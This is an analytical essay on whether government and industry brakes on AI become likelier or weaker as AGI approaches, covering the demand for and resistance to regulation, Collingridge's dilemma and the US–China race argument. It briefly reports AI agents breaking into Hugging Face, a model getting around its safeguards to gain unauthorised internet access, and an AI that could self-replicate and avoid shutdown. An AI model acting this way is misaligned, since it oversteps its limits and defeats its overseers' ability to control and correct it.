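# Whether policy brakes on AI grow likelier or weaker as AGI approaches

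## What counts as a brake on AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as skilled humans. Among people who think it may arrive within a few years, some expect accidents and job losses to make strong limits on AI most likely just before AGI. Others expect rivalry with China, national-security arguments and the money already invested to make limits hardest to impose then.

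Definitions of AGI vary. The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, describes it as a level at which automated systems outperform humans on most tasks, a slightly higher bar than matching skilled people. Much of the debate in late 2026 is about another milestone, recursive self-improvement (RSI), whose definitions differ more. The newspaper uses the term only for a system that designs and builds its own successor with no human help. OpenAI, in *Research acceleration*, uses it for the process by which AI accelerates the development of later AI. RSI has therefore begun by OpenAI's definition but not by the newspaper's.

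A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. As the frontier advances, a law that sets a fixed threshold of training computation will cover more and more ordinary models, while a rule for "the leading models" will still cover only the most capable ones.

A brake is a policy or decision that makes AI development or release slower than it would otherwise have been, whether or not delay is its purpose. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) includes a lower overall pace of progress, a shift of people and money from riskier work to other work, and a halt to some category of work until there is strong confidence in its safety. Brakes defined this broadly are hard to confirm, because nobody can observe how fast AI would have moved without them. For instance, OpenAI reports that its documented work on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September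 2026, partly because existing researchers moved over to it. That looks like the shift of effort Grace describes, but the figure doesn't show whether OpenAI's models improved more slowly as a result.

### Seven steps of strength

Brakes differ a great deal in what they stop. The scale below runs from weakest to strongest.

1. Voluntary promise. A company gives its word, and no state can punish it for going back on it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, says that AI companies agreed under the White House Accords to establish safety standards and best practices; the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.
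2. Disclosure duty. The developer must reveal certain facts but may carry on as before. In its S-1, the filing that American securities law requires before a company lists its shares, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI, as Cotra (2026) noted in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. That duty exists to protect investors. OpenAI has asked for one specific to AI, under which companies would have to track and publish indicators of RSI.
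3. Required audit. An outsider must check the developer's models or practices. In November 2026 such requirements were only slowly taking shape in state laws, White House agreements and Congress, Mother Jones reported in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Audits without the requirement already happen. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, worked inside Anthropic for 11 weeks, but at the company's invitation and with its right to redact what they wrote.
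4. Limit on access. Some people or some uses get the model and others do not. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to build later ones, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*. Governments can impose limits too, as in the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models.
5. Halt to release. The model exists but the public cannot have it. UNN reports that Anthropic recently suspended the release of new frontier models to the general public.
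6. Halt to training. Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model, the first long stage of teaching it from data, until at least January 2027, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.
7. Ban. The activity becomes illegal with no end date. Clear examples come from outside AI: Grace cites the American drug regulator, which barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s.

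The order reflects what each measure stops, not how long it delays a company. A demanding year-long audit could slow a company more than a six-week training halt. How much a six-week delay matters depends on the competition. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called his company's delay very substantial because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage reproduced by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

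A brake can rank high on the scale without being binding, which here means that a state can enforce it with penalties. The number of strong brakes in 2026 therefore doesn't show how many strong laws there were. Anthropic chose its own halts to release and training and can lift them when it likes. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) observed in August that the frontier seemed "sort of paused" across the industry, with no formal agreement. The Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

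### Development, release and construction

A society can tighten its controls on model releases, model development or data centre construction without changing its controls on the other two.

Release is the most visible of these, but a brake on it may do little to slow development. The Indian Express, summarising METR's assessment, attributes the acceleration at Anthropic to unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026. A ban on new releases that summer would have kept those models from customers and cost Anthropic revenue, but Anthropic's researchers could still have used them.

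Brakes on development reach further but are harder to design, because they need something to measure and can change who is ahead. *Slowing AI*, a short online essay on the period before dangerous models appear, argues that a temporary ban on training runs above 10^25 FLOP (a count of the arithmetic operations in training) would hold back the leading companies and let the others catch up, whereas more expensive computing power would slow all of them about equally. Computation is also an imperfect measure, since developers keep learning to get more from the same amount. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed using perplexity instead, which measures how badly a model predicts text. But perplexity covers only pretraining. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, have similar perplexity, although later stages of training had greatly improved the models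 in between.

A brake on construction takes effect with a delay, because a county that refuses a permit for a new data centre leaves existing ones running. The company may also build elsewhere. How much such refusals would slow AI depends on what drives progress, and the evidence on that conflicts. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause Anthropic's recent acceleration. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam, a sceptic of fast forecasts, cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Even if METR is right, the underlying pace of progress may still need a steady supply of new data centres.

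### Outside shock or response

Forecasters can treat regulation as an outside shock to AI progress by estimating how fast AI would advance without it, then separately accounting for the chance that a law or treaty interrupts that progress. Mowshowitz does roughly this in *Quickly, There's No Time*, where he discusses how likely superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) is in 2027 and adds that if companies or governments act together to limit progress, "these timelines become longer".

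Regulation can also be a response to AI progress. On this view, more capable AI changes what voters, officials and companies want, which changes the odds of a brake. The essay *Slowing AI* leans this way. It predicts that as AGI gets close, governments and companies will be more aware of the risks and will be trying to act, and that policies that slow AI now will make similar policies more likely later.

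A made-up example shows the difference between a fixed chance per year and a fixed chance per advance. Suppose the chance of a strong brake is 10% in every year before AGI. If AGI is three years away, the chance that a brake comes first is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. If progress speeds up and AGI is one year away, the chance drops to 10%. Now suppose instead that there is a 10% chance of a brake with each of three large advances still needed for AGI. The chance that a brake comes first is then about 27% whether the advances take three years or one. Real politics probably lies between these cases, because legislatures react to what AI does but still need months to draft, vote and hire inspectors.

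Two quantities govern the response. Call the demand for restraint D and the resistance to it R, and let both depend on capability, c. Demand may grow with capability because more capable systems can do more damage and replace more workers. Resistance may grow because the same systems are worth more to their owners, their users and the state. The hazard of a strong brake, meaning the chance that it happens in a given period if it has not happened before, then rises with the gap

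D(c) − R(c).

Restraint becomes likelier on the way to AGI if demand for it grows faster than resistance as AI becomes more capable, and less likely if resistance grows faster. Resistance could also pull ahead at first and demand overtake it later. People on both sides can accept that alarm and lobbying will increase, but they disagree about how fast each will grow.

Demand for brakes on AI can grow faster than resistance to them and still be smaller when AGI arrives, if it started far enough behind. Even if demand exceeds resistance by enough to produce a disclosure duty, the margin may be much too small to halt training, so whether brakes grow likelier can differ from one step of the scale to the next.

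Neither quantity has an agreed unit, though a single decision sometimes involves both. Amodei had recommended waiting 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build its successors. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait, and UNN attributed the difference to investors' demands and the fear of falling behind.

### How near AGI seems in late 2026

The best-known measure is METR's time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI agent is expected to complete with a given reliability, usually 50% or 80%. METR updated the measure on November 20 in a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which relies on reporting by The Information, says that recent models such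 as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models did much worse on work that calls for judgment. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

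METR's assessment of Anthropic's speed relies on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI builds by combining many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025 Anthropic's scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and METR thinks AI itself probably accounts for most of the change. Infobae reports METR's reasons for caution in *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, and growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low, which would make later growth look faster by comparison. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

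OpenAI's own figures, published the same month, are more modest. Between March and October, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. That is quick improvement, but these tasks are still much shorter than a work week, and OpenAI says that humans remain central to the research. Naam sets a higher bar of 80% success and calculates that AI handles real tasks of only about nine minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after an adjustment in the models' favour for ambiguous requests and faulty tools.

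The disagreement is partly about tasks, since benchmarks favour work that a computer can mark, and partly about what any score can mean. Gregory Lewis (2026), writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that benchmarks can be used to rank models but not to measure how many times better one is than another. If so, "twice as fast" describes an index, and is weaker evidence for a particular AGI date than it looks. Cotra, who works at METR, writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year, while Naam thinks the gap between such projections and real work is widening. AI in late 2026 does very well on long tasks with checkable answers but falls short on work that needs judgment. It is not yet AGI as defined above, and these measures do not establish how far off AGI is.

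### The limit on all the evidence

Nobody has knowingly observed the period just before AGI, and if it has already begun, nobody can be sure of that. This uncertainty affects the politics. *Slowing AI* remarks that much of what changes as AGI approaches depends on whether people realise it is near. A legislator who trusts Naam's nine minutes will feel less urgency than one who trusts Cotra's extrapolation, however close AGI actually is.

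Every argument about restraint near AGI therefore either extrapolates from events between 2023 and 2026 or reasons by analogy. The evidence from those years comes mostly from one country, and companies imposed most of the strongest brakes on themselves. The analogies draw on a longer record, including nuclear energy, human cloning and genetically modified food, which Grace lists among the valuable technologies that caution or ethics appear to have held back. But none of those technologies sped up its own development, as METR believes AI is now doing at Anthropic, so none tested whether a government can keep up with a technology that does.

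## The case that restraint becomes likelier near AGI

People who expect restraint to grow think the approach of AGI will create pressure for it, even if governments don't foresee AGI. They point to four mechanisms, each of which could operate without the others. Danger becomes visible, job losses create a large constituency for limits, and politicians and other powerful people realise that AI threatens them personally. Developers, who work with the newest models before anyone else does, also begin to ask for limits on themselves. All four would raise D, the demand for restraint. The last could also lower R, the resistance to restraint, since a company that wants a law has little reason to lobby against it.

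### Regulation by default

Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, made the general case for expecting more restraint in 2023. He objected that many stories of AI catastrophe assume society will either overlook the risk until too late or do little about it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had given an argument for that assumption in 2017. He wrote that there would be no "fire alarm" for AGI, no event after which everybody knows that everybody else thinks it is time to act. In a 2011 debate he had pictured a small team working in a basement until it found the insights for an AI that could rewrite itself. Such a project would have almost no public effects while there was still time to regulate it.

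Barnett thought language models had made this picture very unlikely. He argued that AI would improve noticeably over years, giving people time to study each model's risks and failures. His evidence was the politics of 2023: President Biden's executive order on AI, the British AI safety summit, a congressional hearing, a statement by leading scientists warning of extinction, and an open letter calling for a pause. All this happened when AI had done little harm and its economic effects were tiny. Barnett expected rules to become stricter and broader as AI improved and more people feared losing control of it.

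Barnett estimated a 60% to 90% chance that before 2035 the United States would adopt rules with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. Developers might have to test a model in a simulated world, or make slightly different copies of it in the hope that an honest copy exposes the others. Such rules count as a required audit on the seven-step scale, so Barnett could be right about regulation even if no government ever orders a halt. He worried more about hasty, badly designed rules than about having none.

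President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, fifteen months after Biden signed it. Models had improved a great deal in that time, so federal rules weakened as AI grew stronger, the reverse of what Barnett expected. The loss was limited because the order's main requirement for frontier developers was to disclose information, and Barnett's forecast still has years to run. Still, the episode shows a gap in his argument, because he said much less about why governments would keep rules than about why they would adopt them.

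The gap is easy to put in numbers. Let *a* be the yearly chance that a government without a brake adopts one, and *r* the yearly chance that a government with a brake drops it. If both stay constant, then in the long run the brake is in force for a share of the time equal to

a / (a + r).

If the chance of adopting a brake in a given period (*a*) is 30% and the chance of repealing it (*r*) is 10%, a brake is in force three-quarters of the time. If *r* is 30%, it is in force half the time. For restraint to be likely when AGI arrives, rising capability has to make adoption more common without making repeal more common. Biden's order was always weak evidence about repeal, and a statute would have been better evidence, because a president can cancel an executive order without Congress.

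### Visible danger

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that many of the problems around AGI arise because it is hard to imagine, so he had come to put more weight on releasing AI gradually and early, where people could see it. He predicted that as AI becomes "more visibly powerful", governments and the public will want to do something about it.

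If Sutskever is right, a halt to release could reduce the demand for stronger restrictions. Developers would go on working with models the public never sees, while voters would judge the danger by older ones.

How people react to harm matters as much as whether they see it. In 2022, the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn imagined a virus made with AI that killed about 1,000 people and dropped out of the news as fast as an oil spill. Stefan Schubert found this implausible. He replied that people understand oil spills and don't expect one to lead to many more, whereas harm from a poorly understood technology that gets stronger every year would make them fear what comes next. Barnett agreed with Schubert.

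Some of what people wrote after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 supports Schubert. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* is a personal account by someone who had worked at an AI safety organisation but never really believed in the extreme scenarios until the incident. In September, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) linked the wider argument about extinction to a year of leaps in autonomy, hacking ability and AI's own contribution to AI research. The newsletter issue *AI 185 preference cascade* described people finally admitting that they thought AI might kill everyone, and many more joining them after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. In a preference cascade, each person who speaks up makes it easier for the next. If one really happened, it supplied some of the shared knowledge that Yudkowsky had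 said would never come. These are impressions from people who follow AI closely, though, so they are weak evidence of what everybody else thinks.

Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares still doubt that people would learn the right lesson from a visible disaster. In *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that an AI able to kill everyone would not make clumsy mistakes first. Any warning would have to come from a much weaker AI, so people could blame something other than superintelligence. If a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, AI companies might say they had to hurry to build better defences. Alarm has led to speed before, when Americans frightened by the Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik in 1957 spent more on science and rockets. Elmore (2025), in *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, criticised people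 on her own side of the debate for hoping that small disasters would bring them easy support.

The claim also needs a definition of "warning shot" that does not make it true automatically, as "any event that convinces people" would. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* proposes a usable test, which is whether more than half of policymakers want to stop AI development. It also cites a study by the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock that brought together people who disagreed about AI risk and looked for the evidence most likely to change their minds. The strongest candidate was a finding by evaluators that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. That finding would have raised the sceptics' estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%, but someone who puts the risk at 1% may well still oppose a halt.

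### Job losses

The approach of AGI threatens most office jobs almost by definition. The people who lose those jobs can vote, and they don't need an expert or an opinion about extinction to recognize the harm. To transform the economy, AI would also have to take over much of management and make decisions without a human approving each one. It is hard to believe that officials, professional bodies and voters would all accept that without resistance.

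The weak point is timing, because companies need time to reorganise around a new technology, and AGI could exist inside a laboratory before most firms had made full use of earlier models. In that case the angry constituency would form too late to affect whether AGI gets built. Its members might also want something else, such as income support or rules against replacing staff, neither of which slows a training run. And some governments will focus on the growth AI brings, even if others focus on unemployment. Sutskever expects a strong push to deploy AI that can learn any job, with faster growth in countries with friendlier rules.

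The American midterm elections of November 2026 gave a hint of the mechanism. Afterwards, The Business Times judged in *‘Beyond our control’* that large Democratic victories and growing public concern about AI had made safety legislation more likely. But it cited security risks and economic fallout together, so the article doesn't show how much was due to jobs.

### Danger to people in power

An essay published in August 2026 makes the bolder claim that governments don't need a disaster to act. People who wait for one usually have Chernobyl or September 11 in mind. In cases like those, the essay argues, politicians could mostly put off acting because their own lives were not clearly at stake, and some acted only when public anger forced them to. AI is different because a single incident could kill everyone, including politicians, and nothing guarantees a smaller incident first. Leaders who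 understood this would treat AI as seriously as a possible war with a rival power. The essay's closest comparison is nuclear weapons. Governments understood what an atomic bomb could do before anyone had exploded one, and after the Second World War both the United States and the Soviet Union at least professed to want complete disarmament.

The comparison with the atomic bomb is better evidence that leaders will recognize the danger of AI than that they will restrain it. Once American leaders understood the danger of the bomb, they built it, partly for fear that Germany would have it first, and the United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on terms of disarmament. A president who believes that AI could kill him may likewise conclude that his own country must control the strongest AI. Fear of AI leads to restraint only if leaders fear the technology more than they fear a rival who has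 it.

One commenter on the essay also doubted that leaders would even come to believe it, because most people's beliefs are emotional and change when something visceral happens, while abstract predictions rarely move anyone. But the commenter thought a vivid scenario, a film or even a video game might also be enough.

The 2020 pandemic provides some evidence for each of them. Governments adopted stay-at-home orders covering more than half the world's population within weeks, far faster than they normally legislate. They did so after people had begun to die, and most of them were also quick to repeal the restrictions.

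### Developers who ask for limits

Sutskever also said in the same interview that AI does not yet feel powerful to the people who build it because it makes mistakes. He predicted that once it does feel powerful, all AI companies will become "much more paranoid" about safety, and fierce competitors will work together on it.

A year later, much of this had happened, at least in words. In July 2026, senior staff at the largest AI companies urged the American government in an open letter to slow AI development so that safety measures could catch up (ABC11, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, 2026). By mid-September, Amodei and Altman agreed that development needed to slow down (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). On November 30, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all pleaded for strict limits, according to VandeHei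 and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026). Amodei wanted Congress to let the government halt the development of any model too powerful to contain easily. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and wanted developers to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold.

Self-interest can explain such requests as well as fear can. A company loses ground if it slows down alone, but may lose little if its rivals slow down too. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, OpenAI said that its September pause in training and evaluating most of its most capable models had hurt it competitively, and it called for common standards so that careful companies would not fall behind faster ones. A binding rule therefore hurts each company less than a voluntary delay of the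 same length, so developers' resistance to a law could fall even if they were no more frightened than before.

Anthropic's delay also suggests that restraint may not have to wait for an accident. OpenAI paused after one of its models got around its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, but Amodei said that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted Anthropic to postpone training its next model. If that is accurate, growing capability alone was enough to make the company halt training, though only briefly and voluntarily.

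Sceptics see a different motive. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect established companies from competitors. He argued that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but the many businesses that make small custom models cannot. His objection is stronger against audits for every developer than against a power to halt only the most capable models. VandeHei and Allen pointed out, in a column Ya Libnan reprinted as *AI leaders beg* (2026), that the eleven weeks since Amodei first called for limits had produced a voluntary accord at the White House but no new laws. That is very little time for Congress, though it is a long time in a race as close as the one Amodei describes.

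### Stopping later

If the will to stop grows as AI becomes more dangerous, there is a case for not trying to stop yet. In 2023, some people who worried about AI catastrophe argued for a conditional pause over an immediate one. An immediate pause would ban any model above a fixed level of capability, such as GPT-4's. A conditional pause would let developers continue until a model reached a set level of risk in standard tests. They would then have to stop improving it until they could show strong evidence that the harm would not occur. One suggested trigger was a model that could complete 80% of the subtasks involved in copying itself and surviving on its own, with 80% reliability.

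The main attraction of a later pause is that researchers could use it to test safety methods on more capable models, closer to the dangerous ones. Advocates also expected a later pause to last longer, because by then there would be clearer evidence of danger and more will to act on it. A rule requiring a later pause should also meet less opposition at first, since no company has to give up anything it is already doing.

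All of this assumes that stopping will still be politically possible when a model reaches the threshold. A conditional pause beats an immediate one only if demand for a pause at that point exceeds resistance by enough for the pause to hold. Its advocates gave reasons why demand would be higher at the threshold, but they said much less about resistance, which would come from a developer with a finished and very valuable model, its investors, and officials who want that model for the state. If resistance rises faster than demand, stopping at the threshold will be harder than stopping now.

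Passing the law early would help, because once it is in force, a stop becomes the default and opponents have to win a repeal to prevent it. The revocation of Biden's order shows that opponents sometimes succeed, but a president can revoke an order alone, while repealing a law takes Congress and is harder. Developers might also attack the test, arguing that 78% falls short of 80% or that the subtasks are unrealistic. Critics in 2023 also noted that international agreements take years to negotiate. A government that waits for the trigger before it opens talks with other countries has probably waited too long.

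### Pichai's self-correcting risk

Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, gave the optimistic view in June 2025 when asked to estimate the chance that AI destroys civilisation. He said that an organisation whose members all work towards one goal can achieve almost anything, but that it is very hard to organise all of humanity in this way. If the danger were really high, however, he thought everyone would at some point want to prevent it, and so would make more progress against it. "There is a self-modulating aspect there," he said (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*). *Google CEO addresses AI doom scenarios with self modulating safety theory* (PPC Land, 2025) described this as a safety mechanism. Pichai did not mention slowing down, and the progress he had in mind could consist entirely of better safety research.

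In the main text of the transcript, he then called the underlying risk "actually pretty high", but an excerpt at the top words the same sentence almost as a denial. Yudkowsky and Soares use the first version in *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, from If Anyone Builds It, where they call it insane for someone who believes this to race ahead in the hope that humanity will "rally" (their word) against a danger he is helping to create. Their other point, that industry and government were each counting on the other, doesn't depend on which version is accurate. People in the industry told them that regulation would fix the problem, while policymakers in Washington told them that the companies had their AIs under control. An adviser they know reported in June 2025 that most of Congress did not believe the companies' claims to be working on superintelligence.

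A little algebra shows how much Pichai's feedback could do. Let *x* be the risk if nobody responds, and suppose that each unit of effort removes *k* units of risk. Suppose also that people respond to the risk they think remains, so that effort *e* equals *b*(*x* − *ke*), where *b* measures how strongly they react. Solving for *e* gives a remaining risk of

x / (1 + bk).

If *bk* is 4, the feedback cuts a risk of 25% to 5% and a risk of 50% to 10%, so greater danger still leaves people worse off. The feedback would reduce risk further only if reactions became disproportionately stronger as danger grew, or if everyone acted as though nobody else would. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the opposite, with each group expecting the other to deal with the problem, which amounts to a low *b*. The formula also leaves out delay. If disaster comes in one year, a strong reaction that takes two years doesn't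 help.

### What would count for or against the view

The simplest prediction is that as AI improves, binding brakes should progress from disclosure duties to audits and then to limits and halts, and repeals should become rarer. American federal policy moved in the opposite direction between October 2023 and January 2025. If frontier models keep improving through 2027 and Washington still has nothing stronger than voluntary accords, the prediction will have failed again, and more seriously, because the danger will have been far more visible than it was in 2023.

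Support for limits should also rise in months without accidents. If it jumps after each accident and then returns to its earlier level, accidents are driving it rather than capability, which would count against the August 2026 essay in particular. Someone could test this by confidentially asking the same legislators every few months whether they want to stop AI development, and tracking whether the share who say yes reaches 50%.

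Congress's response to the developers' requests will provide an earlier test. Amodei's November essay backed a government power to halt training, along with three bills to tighten export controls on advanced technology such as AI chips. The Business Times reported that lawmakers were already negotiating to put the export measures into a defence bill that had to pass by the end of 2026. Those measures would mainly slow foreign competitors. If Congress adopts them without the power to halt training, his appeal will have done more to help the US compete than to restrain AI development at home.

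Finally, this view needs an estimate of how long the response will take. The person converted by the Hugging Face incident still thinks society will react, but had been counting on five to ten years for that and now takes seriously the possibility that there are only six months to two years. A law passed in 2034 would fulfill Barnett's forecast, but if AGI arrived in 2028, the law would come too late to provide restraint before AGI.

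## The case that resistance hardens near AGI

Stopping AI development is difficult now and may be harder once the next model could do most people's jobs. Michael Dickens (2026) makes this argument in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, against people who would delay a pause until human-level AI, which by his definition is roughly AGI. They think weaker models are not catastrophically dangerous and that human-level AI could help with safety research. Dickens expects every obstacle to a pause to grow in the meantime.

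### The price of stopping later

The most obvious obstacle to a pause is money. Human-level AI would be enormously valuable, so companies would lobby harder against a pause and politicians would be more tempted to let them continue. Stock market listings would probably increase this resistance, since pension funds and small investors would then lose money from a pause too.

How much money is at stake depends on what the pause stops. Under a halt to training, a company could go on selling the human-level model it already had. Let V(c) be a year's income from a model of capability c, and let c′ be the capability of the next model. A one-year halt to training then costs the company about

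V(c′) − V(c),

whereas taking the current model off the market for a year costs V(c). If the current model earns $100 billion a year and the next would earn $130 billion, the training halt costs $30 billion and the withdrawal costs $100 billion. A huge market for human-level AI is therefore not enough to make a training halt hard. The next model must also be worth much more than the current one, which is what investors who expect superintelligence believe.

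Dickens also expects forbidden research to become easier to hide. AI that can speed up safety research can also speed up work on more powerful AI, probably by more, because AI tends to be best at tasks whose results are easy to measure. If one person in a garage with the latest model can do research that once took a team of PhDs, inspectors will struggle to find it. This weakens the main argument for a later pause, since the same AI that helped safety researchers would help people break the rules. But that person would also need computing power. Anton Leicht, in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, points out that modern systems use so much computation and electricity that they are difficult to hide, which gives a capable state a lot of control over them. Secret research would seriously threaten a pause only if dangerous models could be trained without large data centres.

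Dickens also doubts that developers would make good decisions under pressure. Some people want responsible companies to stay ahead until the last moment and then use up their lead on safety work, when AI can help most. Dickens argues that pausing at that point would certainly lose them profits, and another developer might build the dangerous system anyway. Catastrophe from carrying on would be only a possibility, and people under that much pressure will find reasons to think it unlikely. Anthropic's behaviour in late 2026 partly supports him. Its 14-day wait before new models help build their successors is far shorter than Amodei had recommended, but the company also postponed training without an accident forcing it to.

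### Collingridge's dilemma

The idea that control gets harder with time is much older than the debate about AGI. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people could control a technology while it is young, but don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Delay makes control harder because people and institutions reorganise around the technology, and those who profit from it become a constituency that defends it.

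AI fits the early half of Collingridge's dilemma, even though Yudkowsky and others warned of catastrophe long before anyone had built a model that could cause one. In that half, people don't yet know enough to warrant control, and a warning alone doesn't give them that knowledge. The warnings about AI did not persuade most legislators that a costly halt was justified, and in late 2026 informed people still disagree about how close the danger is.

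The later half of the dilemma is harder to judge. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article that tests it against several decades of experience, finds that late control often works. Industrial countries put millions of dirty cars on the road and then cleaned them up. Civilian nuclear power, which Collingridge thought showed his dilemma most strongly, became quite safe because the risk was concentrated in a few plants, competent organisations ran them, and hardly anyone opposed strict safety in principle. The article puts AI in a more difficult group of technologies, where one name covers so many different activities that lawmakers struggle to target their rules.

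That description fits the use of AI better than it fits frontier training. Millions of people use AI for many purposes, but only a few companies train the most capable models, and they do it at large sites. Training resembles nuclear power in this respect, though without the general agreement that strict control is necessary.

Under Collingridge's mechanism, dependence should make existing models very hard to withdraw but new ones only somewhat harder to delay. A hospital that relies on today's model will fight to keep it, but it does not yet depend on a model that nobody has trained. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) adds that AI, unlike space travel or the early internet, mostly speeds up and transforms activities that existing jurisdictions cover. This coverage helps with medical or financial uses of AI, where regulators and laws are already in place, but helps less with a frontier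 model that escapes its developer's control.

The success with cars may also be a poor guide. As *Social Control of Technological Risks* acknowledges, letting harm grow and then catching up works only if nature can absorb the harm without sudden collapse or irreversible damage. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that AI may not allow this, because its effects could spread so quickly from one system to another that a later, better-informed intervention would no longer work. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) draws a similar lesson from the internet, where early design choices shaped problems for decades, and warns that the chance to set effective rules may not last.

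Collingridge proposed several ways to keep technology under control. They included maintaining multiple technical options, so that society never depends on one of them, and managing entrenchment, the process by which a technology becomes hard to restrict as it matures. For AI, his advice favours modest early measures that preserve the ability to stop, such as requiring hospitals and power companies to be able to run without any one model. These measures would barely slow AI by themselves, but they would reduce resistance to a stronger brake later.

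### The race argument, step by step

Collingridge's dilemma applies within a single country. Rivalry between countries is another reason for resistance to grow. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. The chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* makes five claims.

1. Superintelligence would compress decades of military research into a few years, so a country one to three years ahead could defeat any rival, including a nuclear power. If AI rapidly improved itself, a lead of a few months might be enough.
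2. China can compete, by building data centres and power stations faster than the United States and by stealing American algorithms or finished models.
3. A Chinese victory could make the Communist Party's rule permanent at home and let it dominate other countries.
4. No arms control treaty would hold in the early period around superintelligence, because a country that cheated could win outright.
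5. Democracies must therefore lead by a wide margin. The lead is also what makes safety possible, since a country can afford to slow down only if it has time to spare.

If all this is right, a month of delay does more harm as AGI approaches. A month lost just before superintelligence could mean losing a war, whereas in 2024 it meant slightly worse chatbots for a while. Officials who accept the argument should resist brakes most strongly when the technical danger is greatest.

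Aschenbrenner cites the 1991 Gulf War as evidence for decisive advantage. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, but a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced destroyed it in 100 hours of ground fighting, with 292 coalition dead against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. Mateusz replies in *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* that the United States has lost wars despite being far stronger. It could not secure the governments it wanted in Vietnam or Afghanistan, and he also counts the later Iraq war as a failure. In his view, even a very large advantage may not let one country impose its values on another without doing morally unacceptable harm.

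These examples concern different aims. Destroying an army is easier than governing a hostile population, and a president deciding whether to pause AI will worry about a rival destroying the country's army even if no rival could govern its people. The Gulf War is still an imperfect precedent, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons and the coalition had already built and deployed its better equipment. A country that leads in research usually has to manufacture new weapons before its lead helps it win a battle. Aschenbrenner's argument that a lead of months could be decisive relies on capabilities nobody has seen, such as hacking that shuts down a rival's forces and tiny drones that find and disable its nuclear weapons.

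In 2024 he estimated that Chinese AI chips cost two to three times as much as Nvidia's for the same performance, and that in a decade China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States had in total. Neither figure shows how far behind China is in late 2026. He worried more about theft. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that China has almost certainly penetrated every frontier AI company in the United States, which outsiders can't easily check. If it is true, racing gains the United States less than it seems to, because China soon gets American discoveries too. Better security would then protect the American lead more than faster research would.

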